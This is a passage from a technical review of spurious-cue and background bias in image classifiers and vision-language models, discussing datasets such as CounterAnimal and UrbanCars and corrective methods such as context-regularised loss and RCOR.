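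A classifier may also rely on context because the object is small, so the two explanations overlap. When Fatima and colleagues tested a ConvNeXt on the inpainted backgrounds alone, it predicted the original label more often for classes whose objects are usually small and off-centre, although the correlation was fairly weak.

Similar classes and unusual views can also produce a gap. On their map of the class "library", Plumb and colleagues found that the classifier had low confidence on photographs of a single bookshelf with no people in view. People may be a cue for libraries, but ImageNet also has a bookcase class, which fits a single bookshelf at least as well. Confidence was also low for the outsides of libraries, even when the building was labelled as a library. Those photographs lack the usual shelves, but they also show a different kind of scene.

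Gkartzonika, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2022), in *Learning visual explanations for DCNN-based image classifiers using an attention mechanism*, trained an extra layer to highlight the image regions behind VGG-16's predictions. For "rugby ball", the layer mostly highlighted the players and the field, and VGG-16 misclassified two photographs that had neither. Gkartzonika and colleagues infer that VGG-16 had mostly learned the setting. This is plausible, but two failures can't show how often it misses a ball shown without players or a field, or whether those two balls were harder to recognise for some other reason.

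### Is it enough for a group to be rare in training?

Photographs without the usual cue are rare in the training set as well as the test set, so the accuracy gap might come from having few such examples in training. Plumb and colleagues tested what happens when a group of pictures is missing from training altogether. They used 50 sets of pictures generated by SpotCheck, in which the classifier has to detect a square, and tried several ways of making it less accurate on chosen groups, such as blue striped squares with orange text on a speckled background.

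| Treatment of the group in training | Classifiers with the intended weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Every picture mislabelled | All |
| Each picture mislabelled with 50% probability | 36 of 50 |
| Each picture mislabelled with 30% probability | 5 of 50 |
| Group left out | 0 of 50 |

A result of zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, so leaving a group out was at best an unreliable way to create a weakness in these pictures.

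The mislabelling results make sense if the classifier learns the most common answer for each kind of picture. When 30% of the labels are wrong, the right answer is still the more common one. At 50%, the labels give no information about that kind of picture, and at 100%, the classifier learns the wrong answer.

Leaving a group out may have been harmless because all its parts appear in other groups. The classifier still trains on blue squares, stripes, orange text and speckled backgrounds in other combinations, and a square looks much the same in all of them. But with photographs, training on other mammals teaches a network only part of what a beaver looks like. In Jain and colleagues' trial, the kinds of image that were scarce in training, such as beavers, usually did rank as the hardest.

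The SpotCheck pictures also have no equivalent of the angler. Their backgrounds and extra objects vary at random, so none is a strong clue that a square is present. The experiment is evidence that rarity alone need not cause a weakness, but it does not test whether a classifier fails when it loses a cue that was useful in training.

Mislabelling was less reliable with real photographs from COCO. Plumb and colleagues counted a weakness as learned if the share of objects the classifier found was at least 20 percentage points lower inside the mislabelled group than outside it. The classifiers learned all the intended weaknesses in 65 of 90 cases, and learned them less reliably for narrow groups than for broad ones. Mislabelling worked in 48 of 49 cases with photographs from OpenImages, where the groups were whole kinds of bird, such as chickens.

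These results suggest that scattered label errors in ImageNet's training set are unlikely to cause a classifier to fail on a group. If the training labels are about as accurate as the validation labels for wild animals, about 12% of them are wrong. That is well below the 30% that rarely produced a weakness in SpotCheck, though the errors could be concentrated in particular groups. Wrong labels in the test set are a more direct problem, because they lower the measured accuracy even when the classifier is right.

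### Dependence without a gap

A classifier can also depend heavily on a cue and show no accuracy gap. The classifier in the earlier invented example recognised a dim tench only when hands were in the picture, so its accuracy is 100% if every test photograph shows hands.

If 98% of photographs show the cue, a test set of 50 has one exception on average, and there is a 36% chance that it has none. Spuriosity rankings can't solve this problem, because the ten lowest-ranked photographs would still nearly all show the cue, perhaps a little less prominently. For example, the ResNet-50 that Singla and Feizi tested depended heavily on the surrounding keys to recognise a space bar, but almost any photograph of a space bar includes other keys.

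When one cue is missing, a classifier can also use another in its place, which hides its dependence on both. In the photographs of tench, for example, nets may have substituted for hands. A ranking that combines several cues avoids this problem only if someone has identified all of them, and Wang and colleagues found no spurious feature in almost two-thirds of ImageNet classes.

### Changing only the cue

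The clearest evidence that a missing cue causes errors would come from pairs of images that are identical except for the cue. For a tench, this means one photograph with the angler and a copy with the angler removed, showing the same fish at the same size, in the same light and with the same label. The effect of the cue is then

(pairs right only with the cue − pairs right only without it) / number of pairs

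As an invented example, suppose that removing the angler from 100 photographs turns 15 correct predictions into mistakes and 3 mistakes into correct predictions. The net loss is 12 percentage points. If the angler made no difference, the 18 changes should split about evenly, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.008.

Some of that loss could come from the editing itself, so a fair comparison should also include a placebo edit of the background. If the placebo edit lowers accuracy by 5 points, the missing angler accounts for about 7 of the 12 points lost.

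Fatima and colleagues (2025) came close to this design by changing the background behind an object without changing its size or position. The table gives two networks' accuracy on central objects: a ResNet-50 with standard training, and a ViT-B trained first as part of CLIP and then on ImageNet. Large objects are 112 pixels wide and small ones are 56.

| Object and background | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
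|---|---|---|
| Large, own background | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| Small, own background | 38.6% | 44.8% |
| Large, random background | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| Small, random background | 8.7% | 7.2% |

The ResNet-50's accuracy fell 19 points when only the background behind a large object changed, 27 points when only the object's size changed, and 57 points when both changed. If the photographs without the usual background also had smaller objects, as with the cups in stadiums, a simple comparison could therefore attribute all 57 points to the background. But the object's size, view and label stayed the same in the 19-point comparison, so the background does affect accuracy, by an amount comparable to the spurious gaps in ordinary photographs.

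The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of a missing cue. A random background removes the usual surroundings and adds evidence for another class, so either change could cause the error. A plain background would help separate the two effects. In Li's 2026 experiment, which included a plain grey background, the buildings behind the airplanes caused the errors, and losing the familiar clouds did no harm.

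## Do more data or corrective training remove these biases?

More data and corrective training both reduce reliance on surroundings, but neither removes it. Two earlier results suggest that larger training sets help: networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k made fewer mistakes on Spurious ImageNet, and CLIP lost few correct answers in greyscale. But objects in web photographs also tend to appear with particular surroundings. If most online pictures of polar bears show snow, a larger collection repeats that association more often.

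### Polar bears on snow and on grass

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for such associations in CLIP. They downloaded 300 to 800 photos of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife sightings. They discarded unclear photos, including those where the animal was small, and labelled the backgrounds by hand with 14 categories such as snow, grass and water.

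Next they used one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M (400 million captioned web images), to classify the photographs using the 1,000 ImageNet class names. They kept the animals for which accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, they labelled photographs with the highest-accuracy background "easy" and those with the lowest-accuracy background "hard". The dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

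| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

Over the whole dataset, this model's accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. The drop is partly due to selection, because the team used the same model's results to pick the best and worst backgrounds. The other 20 CLIP models they tested also lost accuracy, by between 9 and 24 points.

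Adding more data of the same kind hardly helped. A CLIP ViT-B/16 lost 20.9 points when trained on LAION-400M and 20.0 when trained on LAION-2B, which is about five times as large. Training on two collections with stricter filtering reduced the loss to 16.1 and 14.4 points. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the loss also shrank as networks got larger, from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG, the largest.

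Wang and colleagues also argue that training CLIP to match images to captions does not protect it from these biases. In their mathematical model, each image has one number for the object and one for the background, and the background agrees with the label in nearly all training images. If the background signal is strong enough, a simple linear version of CLIP misclassifies at least about half of the images whose background and object conflict.

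One experiment used photographs of nine classes of object on coloured backgrounds, with 80% of each class sharing the same background colour. Fine-tuning with CLIP's objective gave no real advantage over ordinary supervised training, even when the captions named the background colour.

### A test built from one model's weaknesses

ImageNet classifiers mostly lost less accuracy on CounterAnimal than CLIP models did. A ResNet-50 lost 15.4 percentage points and a ConvNeXt-L lost 7.7. This does not show that ImageNet classifiers are less biased in general, because the test contains only animals and backgrounds that had caused CLIP to make errors.

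Choosing test classes by one model's gaps can make that model look more biased than another. Suppose CLIP and an ImageNet classifier each have a 20-point gap in 30 of 100 classes and none in the rest, with ten of those 30 classes in common. A researcher who tests only the 30 classes where CLIP has a gap will measure an average gap of 20 points for CLIP and 6.7 for the ImageNet classifier. Testing only the ImageNet classifier's 30 classes would reverse the result, although the two models are equally biased.

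Wang and colleagues make the same objection to earlier comparisons, in which CLIP did better on tests designed around ImageNet classifiers. The ranking reverses on ImageNet-9, which Xiao and colleagues made by pasting ImageNet objects onto other ImageNet backgrounds. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports the ImageNet-9 background gap for vision transformers of the same size class as some of those tested on CounterAnimal.

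| Network | Background gap on ImageNet-9 (points) | Loss on CounterAnimal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16, trained on ImageNet | 6.5 | 11.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 3.7 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 4.5 | 17.6 |

Some of CLIP's disadvantage on CounterAnimal also disappears when it is compared with equally accurate models. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 73.1% on the easy photographs and 56.6% on the hard ones, while VGG-11, an old ImageNet network, scored 73.4% and 56.1%. The larger CLIP ViT-L/14 still dropped more than a comparable ImageNet model. It fell from 85.4% to 70.3%, while an ImageNet ViT-B/16 fell from 85.0% to 75.0%.

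*From What to How* (2025) used a more mixed set of misleading images. Some came from a search for CLIP's failures, and others covered 50 of the ImageNet cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found. CLIP separated these images from real examples of the class better than linear classifiers did. CLIP did worse when a class name was ambiguous, such as "crane", or when the picture contained writing. The mixture is fairer to both kinds of model than CounterAnimal, but makes it hard to tell how much of CLIP's advantage comes from the ImageNet cues.

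### What CLIP's wrong answers are based on

Another weakness of CounterAnimal is that other things change along with the background. A flamingo against the sky is probably flying, so its pose is different too. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to find out how many of CLIP's mistakes come from the background itself.

Their method groups the small squares of an image into clusters that CLIP represents in similar ways, such as all the squares showing water. It then stops CLIP from using one cluster at a time and measures how well the rest of the image matches the predicted class name:

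importance of cluster k = (s − s_k) / Σ_j (s − s_j)

Here s is the original match between image and name, and s_k is the match without cluster k. A mistake counts as background-driven if the important clusters lie mostly outside the animal. The table shows the results for a CLIP ViT-B/16 on CounterAnimal. The last row follows from the other two.

| | Easy photographs | Hard photographs |
|---|---|---|
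| Wrong answers | 32.1% | 46.6% |
| Share of wrong answers driven by background | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| Background-driven mistakes among all photographs | 2.0% | 3.4% |

Background-driven mistakes accounted for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the two groups. Confusions between similar classes, such as jaguar and cheetah, made up 60.4% of the mistakes.

However, the 1.4 points probably understate the role of the background. The method looks for evidence for the wrong answer, so it can detect a misleading background but not the absence of a helpful one. Suppose CLIP labels a polar bear on grass "brown bear". The evidence for "brown bear" would lie on the animal, so the error would be classified as a confusion between similar classes, even if the same bear on snow would have been labelled correctly.

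Agarwal and colleagues also built a more controlled test, COVAR. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to redraw each one on 20 backgrounds, such as a beach or a kitchen. Further edits changed the object's size, viewpoint or orientation. With new backgrounds alone, the CLIP ViT-B/16 lost 23.8 points on average, with losses ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The redrawing itself may have caused part of the loss, since the edited images were compared with unedited photographs.

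In COVAR, the background caused 15.6% of this model's mistakes, more than twice the share on CounterAnimal. When the object was also made smaller, the share rose to 33.9% and accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%. The same happened to most of the 18 CLIP-type models tested. The most accurate of them, a ViT-H trained on five billion filtered images, scored 65.2% on new backgrounds but only 39.3% with smaller objects.

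According to the study, carefully selected training data reduces background reliance, but the reported figures support this only weakly. For ViT-L/14 on new backgrounds, the background caused 15.7% of mistakes after training on either of two filtered collections and 16.9% after training on LAION-2B. For ViT-B/32, the share was higher with a filtered collection (23.6%) than with OpenAI's data (14.0%).

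### Black bananas and five-legged animals

Models that answer questions about pictures also have trouble with unusual colours and altered objects. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, generated pictures such as a black banana or a boat in a bathroom. They asked models six multiple-choice questions about each picture, on topics such as the objects' type, colour and number. A model got credit for a picture only if it answered all six correctly. In the table, "unusual attribute" covers material and orientation as well as colour.

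| Model | Ordinary pictures | All unusual pictures | Unusual attribute | Unusual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 79.2% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 81.0% | 35.9% | 33.6% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 81.7% | 37.6% | 34.6% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.0% | 54.0% | 52.1% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.4% | 52.0% | 51.4% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.7% | 47.1% | 43.9% | 49.2% |
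| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 52.1% | 52.1% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.1% | 60.0% | 58.9% | 62.3% |

People scored 96.0% on the unusual pictures. Every model did worse on unusual attributes than on unusual settings, though often only slightly. The difference between ordinary and unusual pictures is somewhat inflated because one of the six questions differed between the two sets, and the models could answer its ordinary version about 95% of the time even when random noise replaced the picture.

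Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to an animal or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all answered perfectly on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.1%, and 2.1% for the animals' legs. About three-quarters of their answers would have been correct for the unaltered version. GPT-5 and Grok-4 did similarly badly.

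Removing the background raised the average to 38.1%, so the surroundings were one cause of the usual answer, but not the only one. The vision components of some models carried enough information to count the legs with 95% accuracy, which suggests that the error arises later, when the language model combines the picture with what it has learned about animals. Unlike a classifier that mistakes a feeder for a hummingbird, the model identifies the animal correctly but gets a detail wrong.

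All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores may not describe current systems.

### A loss that penalises evidence from the context

Instead of adding data, researchers can change the training loss. In a photo of a bird at a feeder, ordinary cross-entropy rewards a network as much for using evidence from the feeder as from the bird. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) changes the loss function so that evidence from the context can only increase the loss.

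The method relies on the fact that a network like ResNet-50 ends by averaging over a grid of positions, usually 7 by 7. Each logit therefore splits into one contribution per position, much as BagNet's does. For each position and each class k, let

c_k = contribution to the correct class's logit − contribution to class k's logit

A positive c_k means that the position favours the correct class over class k. The two losses for an image are then

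ordinary loss = log Σ_k exp(−Σ_object c_k − Σ_context c_k)

new loss = log Σ_k exp(−Σ_object c_k + Σ_context |c_k|)

The inner sums run over the positions covering the object and those covering the context. The outer sum includes the correct class, for which c_k is always zero.

In the invented hummingbird example, the bird adds 6 to the "hummingbird" score, the feeder adds 4, and the rival class scores 3. If the rival's score comes from the same positions as the bird, the bird contributes 3 to the lead of "hummingbird" over the rival, and the feeder contributes 4.

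| What the network uses | Ordinary loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bird only | log(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.049 | log(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.049 |
| Bird and feeder | log(1 + e⁻⁷) ≈ 0.001 | log(1 + e¹) ≈ 1.313 |

Ordinary training rewards the network for using the feeder to recognise hummingbirds, but the new loss penalises this heavily. Because the loss uses an absolute value, it also penalises treating the feeder as evidence against hummingbirds. Training requires an outline of each object, which a segmentation program can supply, but the trained network needs no outlines.

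Setpal and Liu tested the loss on ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds and on Waterbirds, a two-class test. In the Waterbirds training images, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. The figures below are for a ResNet-50 with a finer 14-by-14 grid.

| Test and training | Usual surroundings | Changed surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary loss | 82.3% | 74.7% |
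| ImageNet, new loss | 81.3% | 76.8% |
| Waterbirds, ordinary loss | 98.5% | 38.4% |
| Waterbirds, new loss | 94.4% | 79.1% |

On Waterbirds, the network gained 41 points in changed surroundings and lost 4 in the usual ones. On ImageNet, it gained 2.1 and lost 1.1, so the new loss function would give a net improvement only if more than about a third of a user's photographs had surroundings as unusual as those in the test. With the standard 7-by-7 grid, that threshold is just over half.

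The small gain on ImageNet is surprising, because the share of the evidence at context positions fell from 28% to 9%. A likely reason is that each position near the output already combines information from much of the image. The position over the bird can therefore carry information about the feeder, which the training loss cannot penalise. Some of the remaining drop may also come from the editing itself.

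The method is not easy to apply to vision transformers, which mix information between positions more freely. It also does not address colour bias, because the red of a strawberry lies inside the fruit's outline.

### Looking at the object and the whole picture separately

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, keep the context but prevent it from being the only basis for a prediction. Their method, RCOR, first runs a detector that draws boxes around anything that looks like an object and gives each box an objectness score w. A classifier then labels the whole image and, separately, the contents of each box. RCOR picks the box with the largest w × p, where p is the classifier's confidence in its label. It uses that box's label if

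w × p > w_1 × p_full

and the whole image's label otherwise. Here w_1 is the highest objectness score in the picture and p_full is the confidence for the whole image. With only one box, the more confident of the two answers wins.

Suppose an image shows a blurred hummingbird at a feeder, and the classifier labels the box "bee" with confidence 0.3 and the whole image "hummingbird" with confidence 0.8. RCOR correctly answers "hummingbird". If the box instead contains a sharp bee, labelled "bee" with confidence 0.9, RCOR answers "bee". But if the classifier labels that whole image "hummingbird" with confidence 0.95, RCOR can still answer "hummingbird" because of the context.

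The table shows accuracy for a ConvNeXt V2 classifier without retraining. ObjectNet contains photographs of objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because classifiers got them wrong. The last column shows accuracy when each image is simply cropped to its centre.

| Photographs | Whole image | Box only | RCOR | Centre crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
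| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| CounterAnimal, easy | 87.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| CounterAnimal, hard | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% | 13.8% |

RCOR matched or improved on the whole-image result on every set, so for this classifier it requires extra computation but doesn't reduce accuracy. It gained only one point on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and some of that may come simply from combining two predictions.

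The centre crop is an important comparison because many classifiers already use one. It produced most of RCOR's gain on the hard CounterAnimal photographs and nearly all of it on ObjectNet. The crop is made without locating the object, so much of the benefit on these sets probably comes from enlarging whatever is in the middle. On ImageNet-A, however, locating the object made a large difference.

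These results also support the view of Agarwal and colleagues that much of the loss on CounterAnimal has causes other than the background. With the whole image, the classifier was 15.6 points less accurate on the hard photographs than on the easy ones. With only the contents of the box, the difference was still 11.5 points, although a box includes some background around the animal.

SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, benefited more from context. Using only the box lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 82.1% to 77.2%, and RCOR raised it to 82.4%. On Hard ImageNet, RCOR left SigLIP2 1.3 points below its whole-image result, largely because the detector often has to find something small, such as a hockey puck, without the name of the object. In a trial where the detector received the name of the correct class, RCOR improved on the whole-image result.

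RCOR worked less well when the context was consistently misleading. In Spawrious, a set of generated pictures, each dog breed has its own typical setting in training and a different one in testing. After fine-tuning on it, a ConvNeXt scored 37.9% on whole images, 94.3% on boxes alone and 83.0% with RCOR. Adding the context back lowered accuracy by 11 points because the whole-image classifier was often wrong with high confidence.

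Bounding boxes are also a poor remedy for bias from co-occurring objects. A feeder is itself an object, so the detector may draw a box around an empty feeder, and the classifier may still label that box "hummingbird".

### When one shortcut replaces another

Correcting one bias can make a network depend more on another. If training images show each class with both a typical background and a typical accompanying object, making the background useless for predicting the class leaves the object as the easiest remaining cue.

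Li and colleagues demonstrated this with UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which the task is to tell city cars from country cars. In the training images, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. They used group DRO, which gives extra weight to the labelled groups the network does worst on. The table shows how much accuracy drops when one cue doesn't match the type of car and the other does.

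| Training | Wrong background (points lost) | Wrong object (points lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 |

When the method had labels for only one cue, it reduced reliance on that cue but more than doubled reliance on the other. It reduced reliance on both cues when it had labels for both.

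To look for the same effect on real photographs, the team used a cue they had found in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often with the name of a factory, but none of the 50 validation photographs of cartons have one. The team added a similar transparent watermark to every validation image. A standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The watermark affected CLIP less but still raised its carton accuracy by 12 to 16 points. LAION also contains watermarked cartons.

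They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with varied backgrounds. Its background gap on ImageNet-9 shrank from 5.2 to 4.7 points, but the watermark's effect on carton accuracy grew from 30 to 36 points. Training on images with altered textures had the same effect on cartons.

This is much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars result. There are only 50 carton photographs, so a difference of six points is three photographs. The watermark reduced overall accuracy by 25.4 points before the background training and 25.0 points after it, a slight change in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts.

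Li and colleagues proposed Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate final layer for each kind of alteration and another layer to estimate which of them suits a given image. On ImageNet it reduced the watermark loss to 6.2 points, the carton effect to 10 and the background gap to 3.8, while lowering ordinary accuracy by 0.1 points. However, the method requires knowing in advance which kinds of shortcut to correct.

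Later results suggest that the trade-off is possible but not inevitable. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports UrbanCars results for newer methods and some of the original ones, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Wrong background (points lost) | Wrong object (points lost) | Both wrong (points lost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.5% | 8.3 | 10.1 | 61.4 |
| EIIL | 98.0% | 7.2 | 10.1 | 55.9 |
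| Sebra | 91.9% | 3.8 | 14.8 | 23.2 |
| ShortcutProbe | 94.3% | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Peel | 97.3% | 0.5 | 2.1 | none |

With Sebra, the accuracy loss from the wrong object rose from 10.1 to 14.8 points, which fits the familiar pattern, but this loss varied by about 8 points between runs, so the increase may be chance. EIIL did not increase the loss here, although it had more than doubled it in one of the 2023 experiments. ShortcutProbe and Peel reduced reliance on both cues at once, but the version of Peel tested uses a hand-made list and so still depends on human knowledge. UrbanCars also has only two classes and two planted cues, whereas ImageNet has a thousand classes and no complete list of cues.

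### Should a classifier ignore the context?

Researchers disagree about what corrective training should aim for. One group wants predictions that stay the same whatever surrounds the object. Setpal and Liu expect and accept a small loss of ordinary accuracy, since some of the correct answers that are lost had depended on the context. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) uses foreground detectors to separate objects from misleading backgrounds, and *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) pretrains networks to represent objects in the same way on any background.

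Janouskova and colleagues object to treating every frequent combination of object and background as harmful. For example, when a spectacled bear's facial markings are partly hidden, its surroundings help to identify it. In their tests on mushrooms, a network trained and tested on images cropped to a box around the mushroom scored 2.6 points lower than one using whole images, and combining the two did slightly better than either. Mushroom species often grow in particular places, so a person identifying one would look at the surroundings too.

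The choice of test can determine whether using context looks harmful or helpful. In one of the tasks in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, each of two similar birds appears on only one background in the training photographs and on the other bird's background in most of the test photographs. Any use of context is bound to lower the score on that task. Context nearly always helps on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a network that ignores it is bound to do worse. Neither kind of test shows whether a network uses context only when it needs to. A test of that would need clear and unclear views of the same objects, each in both usual and unusual surroundings.

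For general use, the case for keeping some context is stronger. Probability theory supports using context when the object is unclear, and people use it too. The difficulty is limiting how much the context can count. Suppose, in the hummingbird example, that training capped the feeder's contribution at 2. A dimly visible bird that adds 2 would bring the total to 4 and still beat the rival's 3, whereas SpuFix could remove the feeder's contribution and miss the bird. An empty feeder would score only 2 and would no longer be classified as a hummingbird. RCOR has no such cap, so a confident mistake about the whole picture can still override a clear view of the dog.

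Ignoring the context makes more sense when its meaning is known to change, as with the camera fixed on a feeder. A classifier that disregards feeders is probably the better choice there, even if it is a point less accurate on ordinary photographs.
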